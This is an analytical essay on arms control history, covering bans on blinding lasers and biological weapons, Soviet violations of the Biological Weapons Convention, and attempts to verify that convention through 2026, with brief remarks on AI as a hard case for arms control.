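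The two scales give four combinations, which familiar weapons can illustrate:

- A long-range missile in a silo is easy to recognise and its use is confined to a few units. Satellites can count silos, so a limit needs little access.
- A tank is also easy to recognise, but armies keep tanks at a great many bases. Inspectors can count finished vehicles without studying how they work, as they did under the 1990 treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe.
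- Uranium enrichment is hard to classify, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But a country has few enrichment plants, and inspectors can examine them closely without touring its army.
- Much of AI is both hard to classify and widely used. The same chips and similar software can serve a hospital, a bank or an air force, and an inspector who tried to trace every use would see a great deal.

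Vaynman and Volpe expect agreement to be hardest in the last situation, because inspectors would need close access where it is most dangerous.

By these definitions, nuclear technology is relatively favourable to a ban, even though peaceful work is notoriously hard to tell from military work. Biotechnology is at least as hard to classify as uranium enrichment, since a fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a pathogen. Its military use is narrow, but its civilian use has spread widely through universities, hospitals and drug companies since governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972. That makes it a harder case for a ban than it was then, and the secrets at risk are now more often commercial than military. AI is the least favourable of the three, at least if a treaty tries to control its uses.

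The technology does not completely fix either scale, because negotiators can sometimes make two things distinguishable. The SALT II agreement of 1979 required visible differences between bombers that could carry long-range cruise missiles and bombers of the same type that could not. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used an X-ray scanner to distinguish two missiles that looked alike from outside. A researcher who classifies these weapons after the agreement might record their distinguishability as a cause of its success, even though the negotiators had created it.

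The classification also depends on what a treaty bans. It is hard to tell what a piece of AI software is for, but a very large computing centre is much easier to see. A limit on such centres might be easier to check than a ban on military AI, though it would also restrict harmless work.

### Which weapons governments have given up

Lawyers and policy analysts have also studied past bans and listed what the successful ones had in common. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), the legal scholar Sean Watts identifies six attributes that affect whether states will accept rules on a weapon. They are the weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the injuries it causes, how much it disrupts military or social order, and its notoriety.

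Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, builds on this in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), an article on autonomous weapons. Her list also includes whether armies have another way to do the same job, whether earlier law covered similar weapons, whether the ban is clear and narrow, and whether others can identify a violation.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that governments first have to want a ban, and that the ban also has to be feasible. Whether governments want one depends on how they weigh the weapon's military value against its horror or its danger to stability. Feasibility depends on a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, the means of checking compliance, and how many countries have to cooperate.

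Military value is central to all three accounts, so the selection problem affects them too. The other factors are more informative because negotiators can address a vague definition or a missing means of inspection.

The lists explain past cases more easily than they predict new ones, because they include so many factors that a reader can nearly always find one that fits the outcome. Nuclear weapons are notorious, and medicine could do little for most victims of an attack on a city, yet the states that have them keep them. Their military value may outweigh every other factor, but using that to predict new cases would require deciding in advance how much military value outweighs how much horror, and none of the lists includes such weights.

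### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A beam that can damage an optical sensor can also destroy a retina, and several countries were developing weapons that might blind soldiers. The US Army had a rifle-mounted device called the Laser Countermeasure System, and in 1995 a Chinese company offered a portable laser weapon, the ZM-87, for sale.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers internationally in 1986, and the Red Cross then brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts. These experts warned that surgeons could do little for the injured. In October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol on blinding lasers, which became part of a wider convention on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol entered into force in 1998, before any army had deployed such lasers widely.

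The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not ban their research, development, production or possession, and it provides for no inspections. It exempts blindness caused incidentally by lawful uses of lasers, including attacks on optical equipment. Whether the ban applies therefore depends largely on what a device was designed to do, which is also a problem under the BWC.

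Almost every factor on the lists favoured the ban on blinding lasers. The injury was easy to imagine and impossible to treat, few soldiers had been trained to use the weapon, and no branch of any armed service depended on it. The Pentagon announced in 1995 that it would not use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and it cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System that autumn. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

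Armies arguably lost little under the protocol on blinding lasers. They kept rangefinders, guidance lasers and "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. A soldier who could aim a laser at an enemy's eyes could usually shoot him instead. Crootof argued in 2015 that the protocol was therefore a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons, which might offer advantages that armies could not easily get otherwise.

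This objection is strong but incomplete. The US Army had been paying for a device that it then gave up, and a Chinese manufacturer evidently expected to find customers. The campaign and the negotiations may have persuaded governments to drop a weapon of modest value sooner than they otherwise would have. The American decision came a few weeks before the conference finished, which is consistent with that account, but also with the Pentagon having lost interest and taken the chance to look humane.

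An earlier ban on an untested weapon was less successful than the ban on blinding lasers. In 1899 the Hague peace conference prohibited dropping explosives from balloons for five years. States accepted the limit while they doubted that the weapon would work. When governments met again in 1907, several great powers declined to renew the ban, and within a few years aircraft were dropping bombs. Acting before deployment meant that negotiators did not have to argue with generals who already relied on the weapon, but it did not keep governments committed once they learned the weapon's value. The ban on blinding lasers has never been tested by a similar discovery that the weapon is valuable.

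### Technologies that nobody built

All these studies begin with treaties or weapons that people noticed. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas looks for cases that such studies tend to miss. He argues that states and companies have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that people at the time thought inevitable. His preliminary list contains about 160 candidate cases.

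The argument has some force because people easily overlook technology that was never built. Museums, for example, display the aircraft that flew. An adviser who says that "someone will always build it" is remembering the many things that someone did build, and the list is a useful correction.

Maas's 160 cases don't show that restraint is common, because he went looking for restraint and nobody knows how many promising technologies there were in total. Out of 300 technologies, 160 cases would be remarkable, but out of 10,000 they would be fewer than one in sixty. Maas also says that many of the candidate cases need much more investigation.

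Some cases will turn out to involve little restraint. Early electric cars had batteries that were much worse than a tank of fuel, so fashion and drivers' habits may not fully explain why they lost to petrol cars. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered bomber in 1961, after spending about fifteen years and a billion dollars on it. The reactor was heavy and dangerous to the crew, and by then missiles could reach the same targets. A historian who calls the cancellation restraint should be able to show that the government gave up something it still thought useful.

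A few solid counterexamples, however Maas found them, are enough to refute the claim that states *always* build a weapon that promises an advantage. The selection problem is therefore much more damaging to an estimate of the chance that states will hold back from the next such weapon, which requires a full list of the opportunities to build such weapons, including those that states took. The best evidence for that estimate would be what officials wrote before the outcome, when they still expected the technology to succeed.

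### What coding can establish

To compare cases statistically, researchers have to code them, reducing each history to a few entries in a table, such as "hard to distinguish" or "ban succeeded". Coding forces them to apply one standard to every case and lets others check their choices. It also guards against arguing from whichever treaty comes to mind. A coded table can refute the claim that dual-use technology can never be controlled, and it can show that no government has yet tried some combination of conditions.

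Twenty-four technologies are too few for much precision. If they were spread evenly over four combinations, each combination would have six. Suppose states reached agreements on five of the six in one combination and one of the six in another. Even if the combinations made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If a second researcher classified one case in each combination differently, so that the counts became four and two, chance would produce a gap at least as large as this smaller one about 57% of the time, leaving little evidence of a pattern.

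Researchers who code the same treaty as a success or failure are likely to disagree. The Soviet Union signed the BWC and secretly built weapons while other parties complied, so a coder has to decide whose conduct counts. Coders also usually know the outcome, and may judge a weapon to have been useless because armies gave it up. The cases are not fully independent either, because the same few great powers negotiated most of the important treaties and one agreement often served as the model for the next.

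Comparing more cases would make it easier to rule out chance, but it wouldn't show why governments acted as they did. For example, the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 would count as restraint in any table of cases. To learn whether officials gave up weapons they wanted or weapons they thought were worthless, researchers have to read what those officials wrote to each other that year.

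## Why states banned biological weapons, and how the Soviet Union cheated

The United States had been developing biological weapons for nearly thirty years when President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. His officials had argued about the decision for six months, and historians can now read much of what they wrote. Soviet records are far less open, and most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from people who left it.

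### The American review

The review began as a response to bad publicity. In February 1969 NBC broadcast a report on chemical weapons. Richard McCarthy, a congressman who watched it, later said it showed how little Congress knew about the programmes, according to CBW Events, an online chronology of chemical and biological warfare. American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in the Vietnam War added to the criticism. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) recounts that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for the review on 30 April because he expected the criticism to grow.

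Nixon ordered the study in May. Policymakers had not examined the programme for fifteen years, writes the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson (2001) in *The Problem of Biological Weapons*. The summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that the Pentagon delivered its contribution late and that Laird wanted a say in its positions as they took shape.

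By the time an interdepartmental group met at the White House on 30 October, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, were almost alone in wanting to keep a full biological capability. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, made a weak case for it, judging by the minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). He thought agents that sicken people without usually killing them might help capture an island. He also warned that a strict nuclear arms agreement could leave the United States facing a Soviet biological capability it could not match. But he conceded that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents.

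Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, doubted that commanders would choose biological weapons except in rare circumstances, because the weapons act slowly and people respond to them unpredictably. When a State Department official imagined using them alongside nuclear weapons, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked why anyone would need both.

Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon of 17 November, reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014), set out four options. The United States could keep a full capability, keep only the incapacitating weapons, limit itself to research and development for both attack and defence, or limit itself to research and development for defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option. Kissinger recommended it too, with just enough offensive research to guard against surprise, and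 Nixon agreed.

### Which reasons mattered

Low military value is the best-supported explanation. Vannoy's concession is strong evidence for it because it hurt his own case. Nixon's decisions about chemical weapons also support it. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records that he kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides from his promise not to use chemicals first. In the same month, the same officials kept chemicals that commanders were using or said they needed, and gave up biological weapons, which almost none of the officials wanted.

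Biological weapons did have some military value, even if it was low. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes an army that had stocked several agents and a programme that had just "reached fruition" after 25 years. According to Meselson, field tests in the Pacific in 1968 showed that the weapons could kill over large areas, but there was considerable uncertainty about how they would perform in war. Mauroni, who has worked on these weapons for the US military, still thinks that chemical and biological weapons provided a useful step between conventional and nuclear war.

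Meselson gives nearly the opposite explanation for the renunciation. He thinks the weapons were dangerous to the United States because they worked. American scientists were pioneering a technology that poorer countries could copy fairly easily, which would give many states destructive power that only a few had. Because the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal, it had little to gain from this and much to lose.

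The minutes partly support Meselson's account. Kissinger asked whether a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that it could. In November, Kissinger summarised for Nixon the arguments for a research-only programme: nuclear weapons already deter a biological attack, biological weapons are hard to control, using them first would risk escalation and break international law as most countries saw it, and research would protect against surprise. He did not list proliferation. Officials therefore understood the proliferation argument, but his summary does not show that it influenced Nixon. Meselson advised Kissinger at the time and wrote his account three decades later, while campaigning for stronger treaties.

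Cost cannot have mattered much. Vannoy estimated that the production plant cost about $5 million a year, when the defence budget was around $80 billion.

Public protest explains the timing of the review better than its result, because much of the criticism concerned the chemicals used in Vietnam, which Nixon did not give up. But protest made renouncing biological weapons politically attractive. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged him to publicise the decision widely to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it.

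Meselson's influence is harder to measure. He had been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard and gave him papers arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. But the president's science advisory committee had reached the same conclusion, and Laird also favoured a purely defensive programme. Without Meselson, Kissinger would still have received much the same advice from people with more authority over the budget.

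These records show which arguments officials made to each other, but not how much weight Nixon gave each one. Wampler points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. Censors have also removed passages from the October minutes, including what followed Kissinger's question about secret Soviet use of the weapons. American officials were unsure about Soviet capabilities. According to a staff note in the minutes, intelligence analysts had re-examined the evidence behind that year's estimate of them, which left the estimate partly out of date.

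### The problem of toxins

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, the poisonous chemicals that some living things produce. Officials disagreed about whether they counted as chemical weapons, which he had kept, or biological ones, which he had renounced. Mauroni's collection includes an account of a meeting at which a navy captain had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin was.

The United States gave up little when Nixon renounced toxins in February 1970. According to a December 1969 memorandum to Kissinger, the toxin programme was modest, and the Joint Chiefs thought only one of its agents, an incapacitating one, deserved further work. The paper "What Policy for Toxins?" circulated privately in January 1970, and the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists it among the key documents.

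In November, Nixon had justified the first decision partly by the "potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons. That reason applies poorly to the second decision, because toxins do not spread from person to person. But if the government had kept toxins, it would have had to explain why it was still making poison from bacteria after renouncing germ warfare, and its generals barely wanted the weapon.

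### From the British draft to the treaty

By then Britain had been seeking a treaty for more than a year. Negotiators in Geneva had always treated chemical and biological weapons together, but in August 1968 the British delegation proposed dealing with biological weapons first. On 10 July 1969 Fred Mulley, a British minister, presented a draft convention along with a draft resolution for the UN Security Council, as he told the House of Commons later that month (Hansard, 1969, the official record).

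The British draft covered research. The articles reproduced by CBW Events ban biological warfare and the production or acquisition of agents without a peaceful justification. They also commit each party "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of that kind. The draft would have allowed people to study dangerous organisms for other purposes, but it would have restricted weapons work at an earlier stage than the treaty that governments eventually signed.

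Negotiators later removed the research clause, and *The UK and Why 'Research' Was Dropped*, by the historian Walker (2012), has a chapter on the change. The American minutes show why the clause would have caused trouble in Washington. Vannoy maintained that the military could not test its defences without offensive weapons. Kissinger observed that this conflicted with the British draft. A Pentagon official found it hard to separate offensive from defensive work, although McRae thought officials could do it by leaving engineering out of the defensive programme. Nixon's order then expressly allowed research into offensive aspects where defence required it. Under the British clause, the United States would have had to defend its laboratories against the charge of breaking the treaty.

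That gives the Americans a motive for removing the clause, though it does not prove that they were responsible. The final text partly made up for the loss because it banned development, a stage that the British articles had not named. Some of the work that Britain wanted to ban as research therefore became unlawful as development.

Communist governments and many non-aligned ones at first opposed a separate biological treaty. Goldblat credits the American renunciation with helping to change their minds. Nixon's renunciation of toxins also led Britain to tell the conference in April 1970 that its draft treaty should cover them, according to Hansard's *Biological Weapons Toxins*. In March 1971 the Soviet Union presented its own biological draft, and on 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical texts. The conference finished its work on 28 September, according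 to UNODA, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972.

Verification was weak from the start and became weaker. In 1968 the British had concluded that inspectors could not check a biological ban as they might check other disarmament agreements, because medicine and industry used the same laboratories and equipment as weapons work. They proposed instead that the UN Secretary-General automatically investigate any biological attack a state reported.

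The Soviet redraft left out this procedure. When asked in November 1971 whether Britain would try to restore automatic investigations, Joseph Godber, a British minister, acknowledged that the agreed convention stemmed directly from the Soviet text (Hansard (1971)). The British were unhappy enough with the superpowers' draft to refuse to sponsor it in August, and within days they and Canada were proposing changes, according to newspaper headlines listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. The promise to help a country that suffers an attack, which also came from the British paper of 1968, disappeared from the draft and returned just before negotiations ended, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018).

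The treaty's lack of verification suited Moscow, which had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. Washington accepted it because the United States had already decided to disarm. At the October meeting, one State Department official called verification "less acute" if the United States limited itself to research, and another thought the country could then support a treaty for whatever it might gain. Kissinger's memorandum recorded a concern that endorsing the British draft would weaken American opposition to unverifiable promises elsewhere. He recommended supporting the draft in principle, subject to a satisfactory answer on verification, but the treaty never provided one.

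### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Between those dates its leaders enlarged a weapons programme that went back to the 1920s. They set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines, medicines and other civilian products. Its institutes did some of this civilian work, which made the cover convincing, but they also secretly researched weapons for the defence ministry. The ministry also ran its own closed laboratories, including one in Sverdlovsk.

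Meselson describes a plant that the Soviet Union built at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, in the early 1980s to be ready to produce weapons at short notice. Its former deputy director said the plant carried out many trial runs but never made a stockpile. The military also tested delivery systems on an island in the Aral Sea. In 1998 the general in charge of Russia's biological defence told a Moscow newspaper that this work had been "in direct violation of the anti-biological treaty".

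Estimates of the programme's workforce range from about 30,000 to 65,000, largely because they count different things. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, put the peak in the late 1980s at just over 30,000 people in Biopreparat and about 60,000 in the whole system, including the military laboratories and other ministries. These numbers rest largely on the recollections of insiders, since Russia has never published the staff records. They also include guards, technicians and people who worked on real medicines, so the number who knowingly developed weapons must have been much smaller. Even the low figure is about nine times the 3,400 people who worked at the main American centre at the end of the Second World War.

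In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at the military laboratory there, and Mauroni's collection includes cables in which the Carter administration raised the outbreak with Moscow. Scientists outside the Soviet Union could not determine the cause, and Meselson found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s.

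Meselson changed his mind after he led a team to the city in 1992. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies, which indicated that victims had inhaled anthrax. The team interviewed families and mapped where each victim had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on one day shortly before the first cases. Meselson and his colleagues concluded in *Science* in 1994 that an escape from the laboratory had caused the outbreak. This is about as good as outside evidence gets, but it doesn't show what the laboratory meant to do with the anthrax.

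The rest of the evidence came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. Both men had direct knowledge of the work, and their accounts agreed on the main points. Alibek later made a living from his expertise, and historians treat some of his more dramatic claims with caution.

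Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in early 1992 that the programme had continued after the treaty, and in April he ordered it to stop. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the region's Communist Party chief. NTI writes that the programme "supposedly" closed that year. The caution seems justified, because Meselson reported in 2001 that Russia still kept foreigners out of its main military biological sites.

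### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Former Soviet officials have said they believed the American renunciation was a hoax. They had some grounds for suspicion. A retired American general had talked in 1964 about stopping a Soviet invasion with biological weapons, and Nixon's order left room for some offensive research. After the renunciation, in Ivan Bennett's *Should the United States Conduct Defensive Biological Research in Secret?*, the White House science panel he led asked scientists whether defensive work should be secret at all. Secret defensive laboratories are hard to tell from a hidden weapons programme. The CIA had also kept a small stock of agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order, as a Senate committee revealed in 1975.

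The timing weakens part of this explanation, because Moscow founded Biopreparat before the Senate committee reported. American intelligence may have added to the suspicion earlier by deliberately feeding Moscow false information about American biological work. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas examine the evidence for this in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. Disbelief better explains why the Soviet Union kept a programme than why the programme grew so large. Alibek wrote that a tour of former American weapons sites in December 1991 convinced him that the Americans had really stopped, while some of his colleagues still wanted to report the opposite.

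Genetics in the Soviet Union had suffered badly under Stalin, and senior scientists who wanted to catch up with the West could get money for molecular biology by promising the generals new weapons. This helps to explain why the Soviet weapons programme expanded when it did, and it fits Meselson's observation that Moscow knew about the American lead in the field. American laboratories also had an interest in their own survival, but Nixon was able to overrule them, partly because his defence secretary agreed with him.

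The most direct evidence about the decision to sign comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978. He wrote in his memoirs that the military opposed giving up the weapons but told the political leaders to sign anyway, since without inspections nobody would know. If he was right, the generals never considered the treaty a constraint. His account is one man's recollection, published while the US government was accusing the Soviet Union of cheating, but later events supported the generals' confidence. Even after an accident killed dozens of people in a large city, outside investigators did not reach the site for thirteen years.

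Detection alone might not have been enough to stop them, since in Coe and Vaynman's model it deters only a state that stands to lose its rival's concessions. Nixon had given up biological weapons unconditionally, so the United States had no biological restraint to withdraw unless it was willing to restart a programme it did not want. If the surplus S in their first condition is zero, the condition becomes

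δλ(W − V) ≤ k

The detection rate τ no longer matters, so a state will cheat whenever the expected gain from the weapon exceeds the cost of trying to build it. The United States never made a formal complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It could have threatened to restrict trade or suspend nuclear arms talks instead. When Pasechnik's information arrived, Britain and the United States raised it privately, partly to avoid damaging Mikhail Gorbachev.

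These explanations mostly complement each other. Officials had a reason to continue because they suspected the Americans, scientists and officers pressed for expansion, and the absence of inspections and penalties removed the main reasons to refuse. Low risk and weak penalties seem to have been necessary for cheating on this scale, but they can't be the whole explanation, because every other party to the treaty had the same opportunity.

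Historians can't yet tell from Russian archives how much each reason mattered, because the military's files remain closed. Papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, show that Gorbachev received a report about the programme in 1990, which is good evidence of what he knew by then. They are much weaker evidence of what Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues believed when they approved the expansion almost twenty years earlier.

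### What the treaty changed

The treaty did not end any of the best-known programmes. According to NTI, the German and Japanese programmes ended with those countries' defeat in 1945, Canada, France and Britain closed theirs in the 1950s, and the United States stopped its own in 1969. The Soviet Union is the only major power known to have had a large programme when it signed the treaty, and it then expanded that programme.

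What the United States did later is better evidence for the treaty. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to resume production of chemical weapons, which no treaty yet banned the country from possessing. His administration also publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the biological convention, but it did not use the violation as an excuse to restart an offensive biological programme. The low military value of biological weapons may be enough to explain this. But anyone who wanted to restart the programme would also have had to argue for breaking or leaving the treaty, and Meselson counts this effect on law-abiding governments among the main benefits of such agreements.

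The treaty also made cheating more awkward. The Soviet Union had to hide its work inside civilian institutes and falsely blame an anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat, and it could not openly threaten anyone with the weapons. When the programme came to light, Yeltsin and his officials could call it illegal under the treaty. None of this protected anyone while the programme was running, and the civilian cover may have made it harder to dismantle.

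Smaller states had mixed records. Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it, and it built biological weapons in the 1980s. South Africa had been a full party for about six years when its government began a secret chemical and biological programme in 1981. Most other members appear never to have tried to develop biological weapons, but few of them had shown any interest in doing so before they joined.

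## Attempts to verify the biological weapons ban since 1991

By 1991 American and British officials knew from a defector that the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Governments have since tried several ways of checking compliance, from annual forms to a draft inspection protocol of about 200 pages, but the treaty still has no inspectors.

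### What an inspector would have to find

Enriching uranium takes a large plant and a good deal of time, but a state that wants to grow bacteria for a weapon may need only a few rooms and equipment that vaccine makers and food companies also buy. It can also replace its stocks quickly. A bacterium that divides once an hour multiplies about a thousandfold in ten hours, so a government could destroy all but one vial before an inspection and start again afterwards. Counting stocks, which works well for missiles in silos, therefore reveals little about the quantity of germs a country could have a month later.

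An inspector who finds anthrax has not necessarily found a violation, because the ban depends on what the anthrax is for. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, inspectors have to judge whether a laboratory's explanation is plausible.

Newer techniques make that judgement harder. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* points out that the weapon may now be a sequence of design software, synthetic DNA and repeated experiments, spread over several countries, rather than a discrete object. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls the traditional tools of listing dangerous pathogens and inspecting facilities "increasingly inadequate".

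### Declarations

In 1986 the parties to the ban first agreed to exchange information each year, and in 1991 they expanded the forms used for this, known as confidence-building measures. Each government is supposed to list its high-containment laboratories, biological defence work, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, and to describe any offensive programme it has had since 1946.

The parties regard the exchange as a political commitment, and nobody checks the answers. About a third filed in a typical year in the mid-2000s, and about half in the early 2020s. Many of the missing countries have little biology to declare and few officials to fill in forms, so failing to file is poor evidence of guilt. Completed forms are also unreliable as evidence of innocence, since countries can leave things out. Russia's 1992 declaration admitted to past offensive work but omitted much of what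 defectors had described. *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, published on New Paradigms Forum, the website of the former American official Christopher Ford, says that Russia has never properly declared the programme's end and that Vladimir Putin now denies it existed.

Declarations are more useful when someone can compare them with other information. If a government leaves out a large laboratory that a satellite or a defector later reveals, other governments can ask about the omission without first proving what the laboratory was for.

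### The visits of the 1990s

In January 1991 American and British experts visited four institutes of Biopreparat, the organisation that hid Soviet weapons research behind civilian work. Their hosts restricted what they could see, but the visitors left more suspicious, partly because of the scale of the buildings and the aerosol test chambers. Inspectors could evidently learn something from visiting biological sites, at least when the programme was enormous and a defector had already described it to them.

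In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time. Visits to military laboratories would follow once the three had settled the rules. American and British teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including premises belonging to the drug company Pfizer.

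The United States, Britain and Russia never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. Russia insisted on strict reciprocity, so any request to visit a Russian military site could lead to a matching request to visit a Western one. American drug companies disliked being drawn into a dispute between governments. Washington and London also wanted Boris Yeltsin's cooperation on nuclear weapons, and they did not put enough pressure on Russia to make refusal difficult.

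This resembles the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, with the complication that a government with lawful defence secrets and one hiding a weapon would both refuse to open their military laboratories, and would give the same reasons. The refusal left Western officials suspicious but unable to tell which kind of government they were dealing with.

American grants later gave foreign scientists regular access to several former Biopreparat institutes, whose staff badly needed the money. The military laboratories, which did not depend on foreign grants, stayed closed to outsiders.

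### From expert study to draft protocol

Meanwhile the parties had asked government experts whether verification was technically possible. In 1992 and 1993 the group, known as VEREX, examined 21 measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as surveying scientific publications and satellite images. Others required inspectors on site to interview staff, audit records or take samples. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence that countries were complying. They were asked to assess the science and technology, not whether governments would accept the intrusion.

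A special conference in 1994 set up another group to negotiate a binding agreement. By 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text. Under it, countries would have had to declare their most relevant facilities. A new international organisation would have visited some of these at random, sought clarification of doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected violations. To protect secrets, the host could have limited what visitors saw, provided it tried to answer their questions in other ways.

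On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He argued that it would not help catch cheats and would put American biological defence and companies' confidential information at risk.

The first argument has some merit. Suppose 5,000 sites could make a weapon and inspectors visited 100 at random each year. A secret plant among them would have a 2% chance of a visit in any year and about an 18% chance over a decade, and its managers might still deceive the inspectors. If the government never declared the plant, inspectors could not select it.

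Supporters replied that random visits were meant to make declarations more honest, not to catch cheats unaided. A cheat would have to either lie about a site that visitors might see or leave it out and risk exposure. Supporters also pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for fewer and gentler visits. The United States was rejecting the text as too weak after helping to weaken it, while also calling it too intrusive. Both complaints can be true, since inspections can reveal a company's methods without revealing a hidden weapon. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would be a case where no level of access satisfies both conditions.

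Six weeks later *The New York Times* revealed secret American defence projects. In one, the Pentagon built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The plant made only harmless microbes. The experiment supported Mahley's claim that small plants are hard to find, but the United States had not mentioned it in its annual declarations. Critics suspected that officials had opposed the protocol partly to protect such work. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference broke up without a result.

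Other governments also had objections, particularly over export controls, so there might have been no treaty even with American acceptance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the convention as essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings" and discussion of verification as largely stagnant since 2001.

### The Working Group

The parties returned to the subject in December 2022, when their review conference created a Working Group. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the group's mandate to strengthen the treaty "in all its aspects". Compliance and verification is one of seven topics, alongside others such as declarations, national laws and scientific advice. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block the result.

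The group missed its target of finishing in December 2025. By then, delegates had agreed on about half the draft, according to CBW Events. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to act on the report.

The draft contains no inspection system. It would set up another group, open to all parties, to discuss one after the next review conference in 2027. Delegates have argued over what that group may discuss. In February 2026 they disputed a reference to "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase the 2022 conference had chosen so as not to prejudge the issue. Some insisted that voluntary verification could never be effective. Others thought that binding rules could form a core, with voluntary measures added. The United States raised further questions about the phrase in August.

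Binding inspections would cover governments that would rather refuse them, but those governments can also refuse to join the agreement. Voluntary visits are easier to arrange and give inspectors useful practice, but the states that volunteer are likely to be the ones with the least to hide, so the verification system would have a selection problem too.

Delegates also disagreed over what to verify. The United States wanted to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted wider coverage, and some wanted to include Article X, under which countries promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. Importing countries see refused export licences as a breach of that promise, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse them.

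At the end of the August session the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, announced that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations. But all agreement is provisional until the whole report passes, and the remaining disputes include whether the new bodies should themselves work by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, though its daily accounts also show the United States resisting several proposals that most others supported.

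As of early October 2026, the group has one week of formal talks left, which the United Nations' *Session Program* schedules for 7–11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal the process "risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates are already wondering whether a different forum would work better. Its author, Richard Guthrie, suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol would suit investigations of alleged attacks, but it bans only use and gives no basis for inspecting a weapons laboratory before an attack.

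### The American proposal for AI

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised most specialists because the United States had resisted verification for 24 years. Responsible Statecraft reported that Vladimir Putin's spokesman called the idea "brilliant in itself".

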